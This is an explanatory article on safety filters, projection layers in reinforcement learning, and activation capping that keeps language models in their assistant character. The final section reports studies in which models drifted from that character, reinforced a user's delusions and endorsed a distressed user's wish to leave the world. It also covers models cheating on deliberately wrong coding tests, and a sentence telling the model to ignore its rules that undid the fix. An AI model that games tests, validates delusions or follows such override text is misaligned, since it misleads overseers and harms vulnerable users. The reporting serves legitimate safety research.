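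For a single bounded obstacle in the plane, if every undesired equilibrium is either a saddle point or an attracting point, there is provably one more saddle point than attracting points, so the total is odd. The disc has one saddle point with the first controller, and two saddle points and one attracting point with the second. If the safe set itself is bounded and connected, the number of undesired equilibria is even, possibly zero, and half of them are attracting.

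Traps can appear even in a convex safe set that contains the goal. In one example, the agent must stay inside a circle of radius √10 around (0, 2). At (3, 3), on the edge, the nominal velocity is (9, 3), directly outwards. The controller would eventually reach the goal at the origin, but only by leaving the circle and coming back. The filter prevents this, so the agent stays at (3, 3), and nearby states converge to that point.

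Their example of a limit cycle has three state variables. The obstacle is a ball of radius 1 centred at (2, 0, 0), and the nominal system spirals in towards the first axis as it moves towards the origin. The filter cancels the motion into the ball but not the rotation, so the system can circle on the ball's surface for ever, at x₁ = 2.4 and about 0.92 from the axis. No choice of α removes this loop, but a small disturbance would push the system off it, because the loop separates paths that slide to the tip of the ball and stop from paths that escape round it.

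### Safe on one measure, unstable on another

The system ẋ₁ = x₁ + x₂, ẋ₂ = u can run away when the designer requires x₂ ≥ −1. A filter can enforce this limit forever, but if x₁ starts at 2, it grows at a rate of at least 1, and the growth accelerates. To bring x₁ down, the controller would have to push x₂ below −2, which the filter forbids. Mestres and colleagues show that every linear system with fewer actions than state variables has some safe set that causes this problem, whatever the controller.

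Choi, Tomlin and colleagues (2025), in *When are safety filters safe?*, analyse the problem by separating the constrained quantity from the rest of the state, which they call the internal state. In the example, the constrained quantity is h = x₂ + 1, the internal state is x₁, and

ẋ₁ = x₁ − 1 + h.

The filter keeps h non-negative, so h can only push x₁ up. If the equation were ẋ₁ = −x₁ − 1 + h, x₁ would settle whenever h did.

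Control theorists call a system "minimum phase" if the rest of its state (the internal state) settles down when a controller holds some output at exactly zero. A filter doesn't hold h at zero, so Choi and colleagues adapt this test. They check whether the internal state settles exponentially under some non-negative push, which is either constant or depends on the internal state. When the system has several actions, they check whether the internal state settles under a particular controller that satisfies the barrier condition.

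For linear systems with one action, the test is whether the internal state settles without any push. Nonlinear systems can pass in other ways too. If a system passes the test globally, its internal state settles strongly enough, and the filter's rate settings (the counterparts of α) are large enough, then some safe controller keeps the whole state bounded. The theorem doesn't guarantee this for every nominal controller.

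In one of their simulations, the filter had to keep x₁ non-negative in a linear system where x₃ changed at the rate 3x₁ + x₂ + ax₃. Without the filter, the nominal controller reached its target with both a = −1 and a = 1. Adding the filter barely changed this behaviour with a = −1, but with a = 1 it made x₃ grow without limit. The filter still kept x₁ non-negative, so an engineer who monitored only the safety constraint would have missed the failure.

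In another simulation, of a pole balanced on a cart, the pole's angle was limited to 60 degrees. An ordinary filter kept the angle within the limit but let the cart drift away. A controller designed to settle the cart as well still let it drift with a rate setting of 2, but kept everything bounded with a setting of 10.

### Chattering and sudden corrections

Several of these results need a large α, but α can't be too large when a computer updates the action only at intervals. For example, the cart whose position must not exceed 1 might have a nominal speed of 1, α = 25 and a time step of 0.1 seconds. At 0.99 the filter limits the speed to 0.25, which takes the cart to 1.015. The filter then sets the speed to −0.375, which takes the cart back to 0.9775, and the next step ends at about 1.034. The cart keeps jumping back and forth across the limit, which is called chattering and can wear out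 the actuators in a real machine.

The cart overshoots because αΔt is greater than 1, as it was with the 0.6-second step earlier. Each overshoot would be smaller than the last if αΔt were between 1 and 2, but here it is above 2, so the swings grow until the nominal speed caps them. A designer who raises α to keep the state bounded may therefore also need a faster computer to shorten Δt.

Switching rules chatter even without a large α. Suppose a filter allows the nominal speed of 1 while a cart is below the limit and commands −1 when it is at or above the limit. With the same time step, a cart at 0.95 moves to 1.05, then back to 0.95, and keeps repeating this cycle. Shortening the step to 0.01 seconds makes the swings ten times smaller but the reversals ten times more frequent.

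The correction can also become very large where the action has little influence on h. If one unit of action changes the rate of h by only 0.01, correcting a shortfall of 0.1 takes 10 units. Mestres and colleagues avoid jumps by assuming that some action always satisfies the CBF condition with a margin. Near any safe state, the correction then changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the state, though that multiple may be large. Non-convex sets of permitted actions can still produce jumps, as in the example of the motor with a forbidden band of speeds.

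### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is to choose a nominal controller that suits the obstacle. For a circular obstacle in the plane and a linear system that can move in any direction, Mestres and colleagues show that the designer can always find gains that leave only a saddle point, and that equal gains are enough. But much of the filter's appeal was that it needed no knowledge of the controller, and this remedy requires it. A large neural network may also have no gains to adjust. Nor does the remedy work for every obstacle. Mestres and colleagues describe a curved one that traps a particular system under every stabilising linear controller.

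**Lyapunov constraints in the QP.** The designer can require each action to decrease a Lyapunov function as well as satisfy the CBF condition. At the top of the disc, these requirements conflict. With V = ‖x‖²/2, V decreases only if the second component of the action is negative, and the CBF condition excludes such actions. The usual solution is to soften the Lyapunov constraint, but this leaves the agent stuck. It can also create new stuck points inside the safe set, where the system's own drift cancels the weakened pull towards the goal.

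Reis and colleagues remove stuck points on the boundary by rotating the Lyapunov function as the agent approaches the obstacle, so that the pull towards the goal never points straight at the obstacle. In their simulation, the trap at the top of the disc disappeared and the agents reached the origin. To control the rotation, the QP needs another constraint and extra variables (one in the plane, three in three dimensions). The proof covers convex barrier functions and systems whose actions can push the state in every direction. It rules out boundary equilibria but does not guarantee that every path reaches the goal.

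A Lyapunov constraint on the internal state alone can prevent drift. Choi and colleagues gave the cart and pole a second actuator, which applied a torque between them. The nominal controller was set to bring the pole to 55 degrees, but the pole overshot 60 degrees on the way. An ordinary filter prevented the overshoot by pushing the cart, which then drifted. With a Lyapunov constraint on the cart's position and speed, the pole reached 55 degrees and the cart stopped drifting. This method required the additional actuator and a Lyapunov function that did not conflict with the safety limit. Choi and colleagues also assumed actuators of unlimited strength in their analysis.

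**Stability conditions in predictive filters.** A predictive filter already searches for a complete safe plan, so it can also require the plans to make progress. Milios, Wabersich and colleagues (2024), in *Stability Mechanisms for Predictive Safety Filters*, give each plan a cost that adds up its distance from the goal over time. The next plan must then satisfy

new cost ≤ old cost − ζ × (cost of the current step),

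where ζ is a positive number, at most 1 in the standard design. If the old plan costs 100 and the current step costs 10, the next plan may cost at most 99 with ζ = 0.1 and at most 90 with ζ = 1. A small ζ leaves the nominal controller more freedom, and a large one forces faster progress. An agent can't wait at (0, 4) for ever under this rule, because each step there would have to lower a cost that cannot fall below zero.

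This basic version guarantees that the system eventually converges, but the system may wander first and may temporarily leave the goal after reaching it. A stricter version ties the permitted cost to the current state, so a system that reaches the goal has to stay there. Both versions must solve an optimisation problem at every step. They also need either a terminal set with a suitable cost function or a long planning horizon, and they work only from states where a valid plan exists. For the disc, a plan must be long enough to go round it. Milios and colleagues demonstrate the method on a simulated driver changing lanes, using a linear model of the car and plans of 30 steps of 0.02 seconds each.

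**Projecting the controller's parameters.** A filter can correct the gains that produce each action instead of the action itself. Suppose ẋ = x + u and u = −kx, where a neural network sets k. If V = x² must fall at a rate of at least V, then k must be at least 1.5. If the network outputs 1.2, the filter projects it to 1.5, and x then decays at half the exponential rate of V.

*Temporal Attention for Adaptive Control of Euler-Lagrange Systems with Unobservable Memory* (Cirrincione and Fagiolini, 2026) applies projection to a robot arm whose network sets several gains from a short history of the arm's motion. The torque is linear in the gains, so the gains that meet the stability condition form a single half-space, and its overlap with the permitted ranges is convex. The proof shows that tracking errors shrink exponentially, but it assumes that suitable gains always exist. The stability condition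 also depends on the arm's friction, which the sensors can only partly measure. The condition covers only stability, so an arm near an obstacle would need a separate safety limit, which could conflict with the stability condition.

Sometimes no suitable gain exists. *Geometry Induced Contraction Degradation and Stabilization of Learning Enabled Observers* proves this for software that estimates a system's state and scales its corrections by a single gain. If the corrections never affect one component of the estimation error, and that component grows by 5% at each step, changing the gain cannot stop the growth. The designer has to change what the correction acts on, for example by adding a sensor that detects the uncorrected component.

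## What happens when a policy is trained with the projection in place?

For small linear systems, engineers can choose a nominal controller by hand to suit the filter. A learned controller can instead adapt to the filter during training. In reinforcement learning, the controller is called a policy. It tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and adjusts to increase its total reward, called the return. The actions it tries early in training are often dangerous, so engineers want a filter during training as well as afterwards.

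Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, compare two places to put the projection:

- **In the environment.** The policy sends out its proposal, and the filter corrects it before it takes effect. The learning algorithm works only with the proposal, the next state and the reward, so the correction is just part of how the world responds.
- **In the policy.** The projection is the last layer of the policy's neural network. The algorithm works with the corrected action and calculates how each change to the network would alter it.

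The same network produces the same behaviour in both designs. Only the way it learns differs.

### Lost gradients

Suppose an action must not exceed 1, and the reward is −(a − 0.5)², where a is the action after correction. The best action is 0.5. If the policy proposes 3, the action is corrected to 1 and the reward is −0.25. Proposing 1.5 gives the same result. Moving from 3 to 1.5 would be progress, but the reward doesn't change, so it gives the policy no signal to move. Markgraf and colleagues call this action aliasing.

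Many algorithms train a second network, the critic, to predict the return that follows an action, and then change the policy in the direction that raises the prediction. When the projection is part of the environment, the critic evaluates proposed actions, and a perfect critic predicts the same return for every proposal above 1. The slope of its prediction is zero there, so the update leaves the policy unchanged.

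When the projection is part of the policy, the critic evaluates corrected actions. Its slope at 1 is −1, correctly indicating that a lower action is better. But the chain rule multiplies this by the slope of the correction min(1, u), and that slope is zero for every proposal u above 1. The product is therefore zero, and again the policy doesn't change.

With several actions, only part of the gradient disappears. For the two motors that share 2 kilowatts, the slopes of the projection from (3, 1) onto the budget form the matrix

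½ × [1, −1; −1, 1].

If the policy requests one more kilowatt for the first motor, that motor gets half a kilowatt more and the second gets half a kilowatt less. Raising both requests equally changes nothing. The policy can therefore learn to divide the budget better, but not that its total request is too high. If the first motor's own limit of 1.5 kilowatts also applies, the output is at the corner (1.5, 0.5), and no small change in the request has any effect.

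Markgraf and colleagues expected aliasing to do more harm in the policy design than in the environment design. The critic in the environment design is an imperfect estimate, so it is rarely exactly flat and may still slope towards the safe actions. In the policy design, the projection itself makes the gradient zero, however accurate the critic is.

They also prove that the best achievable return is the same in both designs. With some algorithms, the two designs even make the same updates at every step when they start from the same networks. These algorithms use a stochastic policy, which draws its proposals at random, and a critic that rates states instead of actions. Training raises the probability of proposals that turned out better than expected, which doesn't require the slope of the projection.

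### Projection as a network layer

The policy design needs the derivative of the projection, even when a numerical solver computes the projection and there is no formula to differentiate. OptNet, which Brandon Amos and Zico Kolter introduced in 2017, turned a quadratic program into a neural network layer. Such layers compute the derivative from the conditions that the solution must satisfy.

For the motors' shared budget, the output is y = x − λ(1, 1), with y₁ + y₂ = 2. If the second motor's request rises by 0.4, λ must rise by 0.2 to satisfy both equations, so the output changes by (−0.2, 0.2). In general, the program can find this change by solving a set of linear equations, so it doesn't have to differentiate through every iteration of the solver.

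Running an iterative solver each time the network produces an action is expensive, though. Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, avoided it with a simpler safety layer. Before reinforcement learning starts, they train a network on records of random actions to predict how each action will change a safety signal, such as a temperature:

next signal ≈ current signal + g(s)·a.

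The network computes the coefficients g(s) from the state s, and the prediction is linear in the action a. If the signal must not exceed C, the permitted actions form a half-space, and a formula gives the permitted action nearest to the one the policy proposes. Suppose a data centre is at 24 degrees with a limit of 25, g is 2 and the policy proposes an action of 1. The predicted temperature is 26, so the layer reduces the action to 0.5.

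Dalal and colleagues simulated tasks in which an object had to stay inside a region. They report no violations during training with the layer, and faster learning than without it. They kept a small margin from the boundary to allow for inertia. The layer predicts only one step ahead, so it suits systems where an action can correct a problem almost immediately.

The formula also assumes that at most one limit is active. With several limits, it applies only the correction with the largest multiplier. For the motor request (3, 1), the multiplier is 1 for the shared budget and 1.5 for the first motor's own limit. The layer would therefore correct only for the motor's own limit and return (1.5, 1), which still exceeds the budget by half a kilowatt.

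More recent layers handle many constraints at once. In *Πnet*, Grontas, Terpin and colleagues (2025) split the constraints into two sets that are each easy to project onto, such as a plane and a box. Their layer alternates between the two sets and converges to the nearest point that lies in both. If it stops early, the output still satisfies every equality constraint but may slightly violate some inequalities.

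Πnet was tested on optimisation problems with up to 1,000 variables, 500 equalities and 500 inequalities. A solution counted as optimal if it violated no constraint by more than 0.001 and its objective value was within 5% of a conventional solver's. Πnet met this standard on the vast majority of the test problems with non-convex objectives. DC3, an earlier method that repairs violations step by step, was slightly faster per answer, but on the large problems its violations and objective values were too high for the answers to be useful. A layer built on a general-purpose solver was more accurate than DC3 but less accurate than Πnet, and took about 14 hours to train on the large problems. All three learned methods produced answers much faster than the conventional solver.

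Πnet requires convex constraints. Grontas and colleagues used it to plan the paths of several vehicles within their speed and acceleration limits, but left out collision avoidance, which is not convex. They also advise against training a network without constraints and adding the projection afterwards, because this can give worse results.

### Environment or policy?

Markgraf and colleagues tested both designs on balancing a pendulum, balancing a quadrotor, steering around three obstacles, and running a building's battery and heat pump. They also tried three remedies for aliasing, all based on the squared distance between the proposed and corrected actions, multiplied by a weight w.

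In the environment design, a **reward penalty** subtracts this amount from the reward. In the earlier example with w = 1, the penalty is 4 for a proposal of 3 but only 0.25 for a proposal of 1.5, so the policy is trained towards lower proposals. In the policy design, the effect of a reward penalty on the proposal would still be multiplied by a slope of zero. A **distance loss** can instead pull the proposal directly towards the corrected action, but this pull disappears at the boundary and ignores how the current action affects later corrections. The paper's new remedy is a **penalty critic**, a separate network that predicts all future penalties from the uncorrected proposal. It can move the policy away from the boundary and into the safe set.

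The table gives mean returns for TD3, an algorithm with a deterministic policy, which always proposes the same action in a given state. Returns closer to zero are better. For each remedy, the table shows the best result among weights of 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 2.

| Task | Environment, no remedy | Environment, reward penalty | Policy, no remedy | Policy, distance loss | Policy, penalty critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
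| Pendulum | −11.5 | −13.2 | −10.5 | −8.1 | −7.5 |
| Quadrotor | −49.4 | −42.8 | −66.3 | −49.3 | −44.3 |
| Obstacles | −34.2 | −32.7 | −51.3 | −26.1 | −31.0 |
| Building | −16.1 | −18.7 | −26.5 | −13.6 | −12.6 |

Without a remedy, the policy design did clearly worse than the environment design on three of the four tasks, partly because some training runs never converged. This fits the prediction about lost gradients. With a remedy, it did better on three tasks and about equally well on the quadrotor. The distance loss worked best around obstacles, where the best safe action is usually on the boundary anyway.

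These comparisons somewhat favor the remedies, since each uses its best weight while the unmodified designs have nothing to tune. Results also varied widely between runs. Still, statistical tests indicated that, on every task, at least one improved version of the policy design matched or beat the environment design with penalties.

The policy design took about 3.6 to 12.5 times as much computing time, mostly because it calculated slopes with a general-purpose layer. Markgraf and colleagues expect newer layers such as Πnet to reduce this. For now, the environment design looks like the sensible starting point, because it works with existing algorithms unchanged and the plain version rarely fails badly with TD3.

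With A2C, which uses a stochastic policy, the two unmodified designs gave identical results, as the proof requires. Penalties greatly improved results on the pendulum and the quadrotor but worsened them on the obstacle task.

### Does filtering limit what a policy can learn?

Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, prove that using a sufficiently permissive filter during training does not lower the performance a policy can eventually reach. Many researchers have assumed that filtering during training does lower it.

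The theorem assumes a perfect filter, which always returns a safe action and never changes an action that is already safe. An action is safe if it is certain to keep the system in the viability kernel, the largest set of states in which the system can be kept indefinitely. Training must also start inside that set, rewards must be bounded, and neither the system nor the filter may change over time.

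Under these assumptions, the system never fails during training. An algorithm that converges on ordinary problems also converges with the filter in place, provided its usual conditions, such as enough exploration, still hold. If the learned policy's return is within ε of the best possible in the filtered environment, then the policy and filter together achieve a return within ε of the best any never-failing policy could achieve.

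The main step of the proof is short. If φ(a) is the filter's output for a proposal a, and Q is the return that follows an action, then

max over all a of Q(φ(a)) = max over safe a of Q(a).

In every state, the filter can output any safe action and no unsafe ones, so the filtered problem has the same optimal return as the problem of finding the best safe policy. The proof doesn't require the filter to choose the nearest safe action, so it also covers filters that switch to a prepared safe action.

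The equality fails if the filter blocks safe actions. In the earlier example, a filter with a limit of 0.4 instead of 1 would block the best action, 0.5, and training could not recover it. Many practical filters block safe actions, including CBF filters that slow a system well before the boundary and filters based on a cautious estimate of the safe set. The theorem also doesn't cover how long learning takes, so it is consistent with the stalled training runs that Markgraf and colleagues observed.

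Oh and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated car with two tasks, reaching a goal among four pillars and driving quickly around a circle inside a square wall. They used two approximate filters, both of which override unsafe actions with a learned fallback policy:

- One filter relied on a neural network's estimate of whether the car was safe. Some violations occurred, but fewer than with either of two standard learning methods that had no filter.
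- The other simulated the fallback policy for up to 100 steps and accepted an action only if the car could come to a stop. No violations occurred in five training runs on each task.

With either filter, the final return matched or exceeded that of the unfiltered methods. On the circle task, the simulation-based filter also sped up learning, probably because the car spent less time on attempts that would have ended at the wall.

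The violation counts cover only the training of the task policy, which took 100,000 to 150,000 steps. Before that, the fallback policy trained for 2 million steps in the simulator, although one filter can serve many tasks. For a real machine, the result therefore depends on having a good simulator.

### Training the controller and the filter together

Training can also adjust the filter's settings. In *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters*, Chen, Mestres and colleagues (2026) address the stuck points that filters create by jointly adjusting the nominal controller's gains, the CBF's rate setting α and the weighting in the filter's distance.

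Their method simulates the filtered system from 512 random starting points and adds up each path's distance from the goal over time. It then differentiates this total through the simulation, including the filter's closed-form correction, and changes the settings to reduce it. The projection still blocks part of the gradient at an obstacle's edge, but the part for motion along the edge survives, and that motion largely determines whether an agent slides off or gets stuck.

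Each update must also satisfy conditions that keep the nominal controller stable without the filter. If the controller is stable when training starts, engineers can therefore stop training at any time and the controller will still be stable.

Chen and colleagues tested the method on agents that set their own velocity in a plane:

| Safe set | Stuck points before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
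| Inside of a disc | Two, one of them attracting | None observed |
| Outside of a disc | One, attracting | One, apparently not attracting |
| Box with five elliptical obstacles | Four, three of them attracting | Some, none attracting |

After training, every simulated path reached the goal. The stuck point that remains outside the disc is unavoidable with this kind of controller. But the simulations only sampled possible paths, and the method doesn't guarantee that training will remove every trap. The method currently covers only linear systems with linear controllers, which are far simpler than the neural networks used in most reinforcement learning.

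For the five obstacles, the method merges all the limits into one smooth barrier function so that the closed-form correction still applies. The merged function can be lower than the smallest individual barrier function by up to log(M)/β, where M is the number of limits and β is a smoothing setting. With five obstacles, four walls and β = 5, the gap is at most about 0.44, so the agent loses some safe space in exchange for simpler training.

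### Removing the filter after training

A policy that is optimal with a filter can be dangerous without it. Suppose the reward rises with the action, and the filter caps the action at 1. Proposals of 1, 3 and 100 all earn the same reward, so training doesn't favor 1 over the others. If an engineer then removes the filter, the policy may send 100 to the motor. The theorem of Oh and colleagues doesn't cover this case, because it applies only when the same filter stays in place.

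In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) measured the effect on an agent that had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles or walls. They trained it with a CBF filter, with a reward penalty for unsafe proposals, with both, or with neither, and tested each version in 1,000 random environments.

| Training | Success with filter | Success without filter |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |
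| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Penalty only | Not reported | 91.9% |
| Neither | Not reported | 51.4% |

The two policies trained with the filter looked almost identical when it was on. When it was off, the policy trained with the filter alone did worse than the one trained without a filter, probably because the filter had prevented the collisions from which the policy could have learned to avoid obstacles.

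The penalty accounts for most of the improvement in unfiltered performance. Adding the filter during training raised success by only 0.8 percentage points over the penalty alone, a difference that could be due to chance, although it grew to about 4 points when the agent's movements were noisy. The filter more clearly made training safer and faster.

Yang and colleagues also trained a humanoid robot with both methods and ran it without a filter, arguing that noisy sensors make a runtime filter hard to use on such a robot. It walked around obstacles even when its commands directed it toward them, and it climbed stairs with 30-centimetre risers where a robot trained with neither method stumbled. Training with penalties makes a policy safer, but it doesn't replace the filter's guarantee. In the navigation test, removing the filter raised the failure rate of even the best policy from 1% to 7.3%.

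Engineers can look for this dependence before removing the filter by recording how often it intervenes and how large its corrections are. Frequent large corrections suggest that the policy has not learned the limits and that aliasing may be holding back its training. They also mean that any error in the filter's model or sensors will affect much of what the system does. In the quadrotor task of Markgraf and colleagues, the unmodified policy design needed about 200 corrections per test episode and had the worst return. In the environment design, a penalty with w = 2 cut the average number of corrections from 194 to 46 and improved the return from −49.4 to −42.8.

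A policy can avoid corrections by becoming too cautious, so a low count alone does not show that the policy is good. On the pendulum, the same penalty eliminated corrections, but the return fell from −11.5 to −45.5. Even a good policy will need frequent small corrections where the best route runs along the edge of the safe set, as it does among obstacles.

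## How does capping activations keep a language model in character?

Activation capping, which corrects a language model's hidden states while the model runs, enforces a single linear inequality at each layer it edits.

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers. Qwen 3 32B has 64 of them and Llama 3.3 70B has 80. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, write the effect of one layer as

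xᵢ₊₁ = xᵢ + cᵢ,

where xᵢ is the hidden state that enters layer i and cᵢ is the layer's own contribution. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. *VIAS* (2026) describes it as the representation from which the model chooses its next token, so an edit partway through the stack changes what the model writes.

### From 275 characters to one direction

Language models learn to imitate many characters from their training text, and later training makes them play a helpful assistant by default. To locate this assistant among the other characters, *The Assistant Axis* asked three open models to play 275 roles, such as editor, jester and ghost. It combined five sets of instructions for each role with 240 questions, which gave 1,200 responses per role. Another language model judged how fully each response stayed in role. The paper then averaged the hidden states over the responses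 that stayed in role to get a vector for each role, and made a similar vector for the model answering as itself.

The Assistant Axis, computed separately at each layer, is the average default vector minus the average vector of the fully played roles. The researchers also found the direction along which the role vectors differ most from one another, without using the default vector. The two directions were similar, with a cosine similarity above 0.71 at the middle layer of each model (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular). Consultants and reviewers are at one end, and ghosts and bards are at the other.

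Moving hidden states along the axis changes the model's behaviour. When asked to act as an economist, Qwen normally still answered that Alibaba had developed it. When the researchers pushed its hidden states away from the assistant end, it claimed to have been born in São Paulo.

### Drift in conversation

The researchers next had other language models play users in 100 conversations on each of four subjects, with up to 15 turns per conversation. The tested models stayed near the assistant end when helping with code and mostly stayed there when helping with writing. They moved away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical discussions about AI.

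In one conversation, a simulated user became convinced that Qwen was conscious. Qwen hedged at first, but after the user mentioned that relatives were worried, it replied, "You're not losing touch with reality." By then its hidden states had moved far from the assistant end.

The researchers measured the danger more systematically by giving models many different roles in a first turn and making a harmful request in the second. Models complied more often the further the first turn had moved them from the assistant end, with a moderate correlation of between 0.39 and 0.52.

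### The capping rule

Capping sets a floor τ for the component along the axis. If v is the axis and h is the hidden state, the rule is

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0).

The minimum is zero unless the component ⟨h, v⟩ is below the floor, in which case the rule adds just enough of v to raise it to the floor.

For example, let h = (1, 0), τ = 1 and v be the unit vector (0.6, 0.8). The component of h along v is 0.6, which is 0.4 below τ. The rule adds 0.4 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.24, 0.32) to h and returns (1.24, 0.32), whose component along v is exactly 1. This moves h by 0.4. No admissible point is closer to h, because moving a vector by some distance changes its component along a unit vector by at most that distance, and the component had to rise by 0.4.

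Capping is therefore exactly the projection onto the half-space ⟨h, v⟩ ≥ τ, given by the earlier half-space formula with a = −v and b = −τ, but only if v has length 1. If v were twice as long, the rule would raise ⟨h, v⟩ by four times the shortfall. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* reports that the English axis at layer 32 of Qwen has a length of about 23 before rescaling, so the scaling matters in practice.

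Two other common edits also use a single direction. Additive steering adds the same vector to every hidden state, even those that need no correction. It isn't a projection, because it has no admissible set and applying it again moves the state further. Directional ablation removes the component along v. This is a projection onto the hyperplane ⟨h, v⟩ = 0, but it changes every state that has a positive or negative component along v. Researchers have used ablation to control whether models refuse requests.

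| Edit | Formula for a unit vector v | (1, 0) becomes | (2, 0) becomes | Projection? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capping, τ = 1 | h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0) | (1.24, 0.32) | (2, 0) | Onto a half-space |
| Additive steering, s = 0.4 | h + sv | (1.24, 0.32) | (2.24, 0.32) | No |
| Directional ablation | h − ⟨h, v⟩v | (0.64, −0.48) | (1.28, −0.96) | Onto a hyperplane |

The state (2, 0) already has a component of 1.2, so only capping leaves it unchanged. Anthropic, where some of the researchers work, gives this as the reason for the method, since constant steering towards the assistant could also reduce harmful responses but risks making the model less capable.

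It is less clear that the difference between capping and addition matters much in practice. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (Meek, Cox and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on coding tasks whose tests were deliberately wrong, so a model could pass them only by cheating. The direction used was associated with cheating, so the cap was a ceiling instead of a floor. Without any edit, Qwen3.5-27B cheated in 27% of runs and solved 75% of the original, uncorrupted tasks.

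| Edit along the cheating direction | Cheated | Solved the original tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 75% |
| Ceiling of −8 | 3% | 77% |
| Ceiling of −12 | 0% | 72% |
| Adding −2 | 3% | 72% |
| Adding −6 | 0% | 77% |

Each figure comes from only 60 runs, so the differences between the two methods could easily be due to chance. Meek and colleagues still see advantages to capping in principle, because it alters fewer states and limits where they can go. But they conclude that addition had similar effects and was simpler.

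### Choosing the floor and the layers

For the Assistant Axis, the researchers chose the floor from 912,000 responses, which included role-play and the default assistant. They tried the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of the components in these responses, and the 25th gave the best balance between safety and capability. That value was also close to the default assistant's average, so capping probably raises some hidden states even in ordinary replies.

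They also varied how many adjacent layers to cap and where. Layers 46 to 53 worked best for Qwen, and layers 56 to 71 worked best for Llama. They applied the cap to every token.

They tested each setting on 1,100 prompts that ask the model to adopt a persona likely to comply with a harmful request. Four further tests checked for lost capability: IFEval for following instructions, MMLU Pro for general knowledge, GSM8k for mathematics and EQ-Bench for emotional intelligence. With the best settings, harmful responses fell by nearly 60% with no loss of overall performance on the four tests. (Anthropic's own summary gives the reduction as roughly 50%.)

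Capping has a large effect for one inequality per layer, but many harmful responses remain. Without capping, the persona prompts obtained harmful responses 65.3% to 88.5% of the time, depending on the model, so a 60% reduction would leave about 26% to 35%. The same questions without a persona obtained harmful responses only 0.5% to 4.5% of the time. The researchers chose the best settings using these same tests, so the figures may somewhat overstate the effect.

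As a further check, they replayed several troubling conversations with the same user messages and the cap switched on:

- Qwen had been playing a broker of inside information. With the cap, it still accepted the role but refused the unethical requests or suggested legal alternatives.
- In the conversation about AI consciousness, it hedged throughout and did not reinforce the user's delusions.
- Llama had endorsed a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind. With the cap, it recognised the messages as signs of serious distress.

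The researchers do not claim that the capped replies were the best way to treat a person at risk. They also note that they tested no frontier models and no models that used step-by-step reasoning.

### Why cap several layers?

*The Assistant Axis* had to cap several layers at once, which may be because each layer adds to the residual stream and can undo an earlier cap. Suppose the software raises the component to a floor of 1 after layer 46, and layer 47 then adds −0.3 to it. The component is now 0.7, and only another cap can restore it. Each layer also has its own axis and floor, so a state that satisfies one layer's limit may violate the next layer's.

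Patrawala and colleagues found that in five of the seven model families they studied, each layer's contribution tended to point partly opposite to the previous layer's, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. When they artificially increased one layer's contribution, the next layer opposed it more strongly. But they did not test capping, and the effect was strongest in the first two-thirds of each model. The capped layers begin just after that, about 72% of the way through Qwen and 70% through Llama, so this opposition may explain only part of why caps are needed at several layers.

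Other experiments found resistance to steering. In *Interpretability without actionability* (2026), an intervention at one layer had no effect, and the paper suggests that later layers compensated for it. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes models that returned to the subject partway through a reply while steering was still pushing them away from it, although some influence of the steering remained.

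Intervening at one layer can still be enough. *The Assistant Axis* itself reduced harmful responses by adding a vector at a single middle layer, and Meek and colleagues capped only layer 35. The size of the correction is a plausible explanation. Addition can push a state well past the point where later layers would cancel the effect, and Meek and colleagues could make their ceiling stricter until the cheating stopped. A cap at the assistant's ordinary level moves the state only as far as the floor, so the state drops below the floor again if the next layer reverses any of the correction.

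Even with several caps, roughly the last ten layers of Qwen run without one, and they can still change what the model writes.

### What is being stabilised?

The word "drift" suggests that each message in a conversation pushes the model further from its usual character. If so, the content of a user's message should predict how far the model moves from one turn to the next. Alternatively, each message might largely determine the model's position, regardless of where it was before.

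*The Assistant Axis* compared these possibilities using 15,000 user messages. A statistical model based on the meaning of the latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the next reply's position along the axis, but only 10% of the variation in the change from the previous reply. This favours the second possibility. The conversation with the fictional broker also fits it. After several ordinary how-to questions, the uncapped model returned to the assistant's usual range and refused the next harmful request about half the time.

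Earlier turns still matter because they influence what the user writes next. Someone who has received ten encouraging replies to a delusion will probably send a different eleventh message from someone who has received ten cautious ones. A cap could therefore prevent escalation by changing the replies the user reacts to. The replays could not test this because they kept the user's messages fixed. A real user might calm down after a cautious reply or push harder, so a proper test of stability would have to let the user respond.

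Evidence from real work also suggests that drift does not have to build up slowly. Ding, Yu and colleagues (*ContextEcho*, 2026) collected 57 long sessions with AI agents, most of them for programming. They copied a session's text up to a chosen point, asked the model an unrelated question and then discarded the copy, so the question could not affect the session. After a long session, a model that normally denies having preferences might name Python as its favourite language.

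In one representative session, 17 of 23 models scored at least 0.3 points lower for assistant-like style, on a scale from 0 to 3, than they did after meaningless filler text of equal length. The drop often appeared by the first measurement and did not grow steadily. Text from unrelated sessions had a similar effect, so the drop did not require a particular session's history.

This does not necessarily contradict the finding that coding keeps models near the assistant end, because the two studies measured different things. Ding and colleagues scored the style of written answers, in sessions that could last thousands of steps, and did not look at hidden states. They also found that inserting one short exchange reminding the model of its role restored the usual style in nearly all the models they measured, without requiring access to the model's internals. Control experiments suggest that other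 interruptions might work similarly.

However, one instruction in a prompt can override another. Meek and colleagues reduced cheating to 2% by giving the model written principles against it, which worked about as well as most of their edits to hidden states. Adding a sentence that told the model to ignore any rule that stopped it from passing the tests undid most of the improvement. A user cannot switch off a cap by writing such a sentence, but may find wording that produces harmful replies from states above the floor.

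### An English floor in other languages

The original axis and floor came from English conversations. In November 2026, *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* repeated the procedure in 31 languages, using Qwen and a smaller set of 30 roles and 50 questions.

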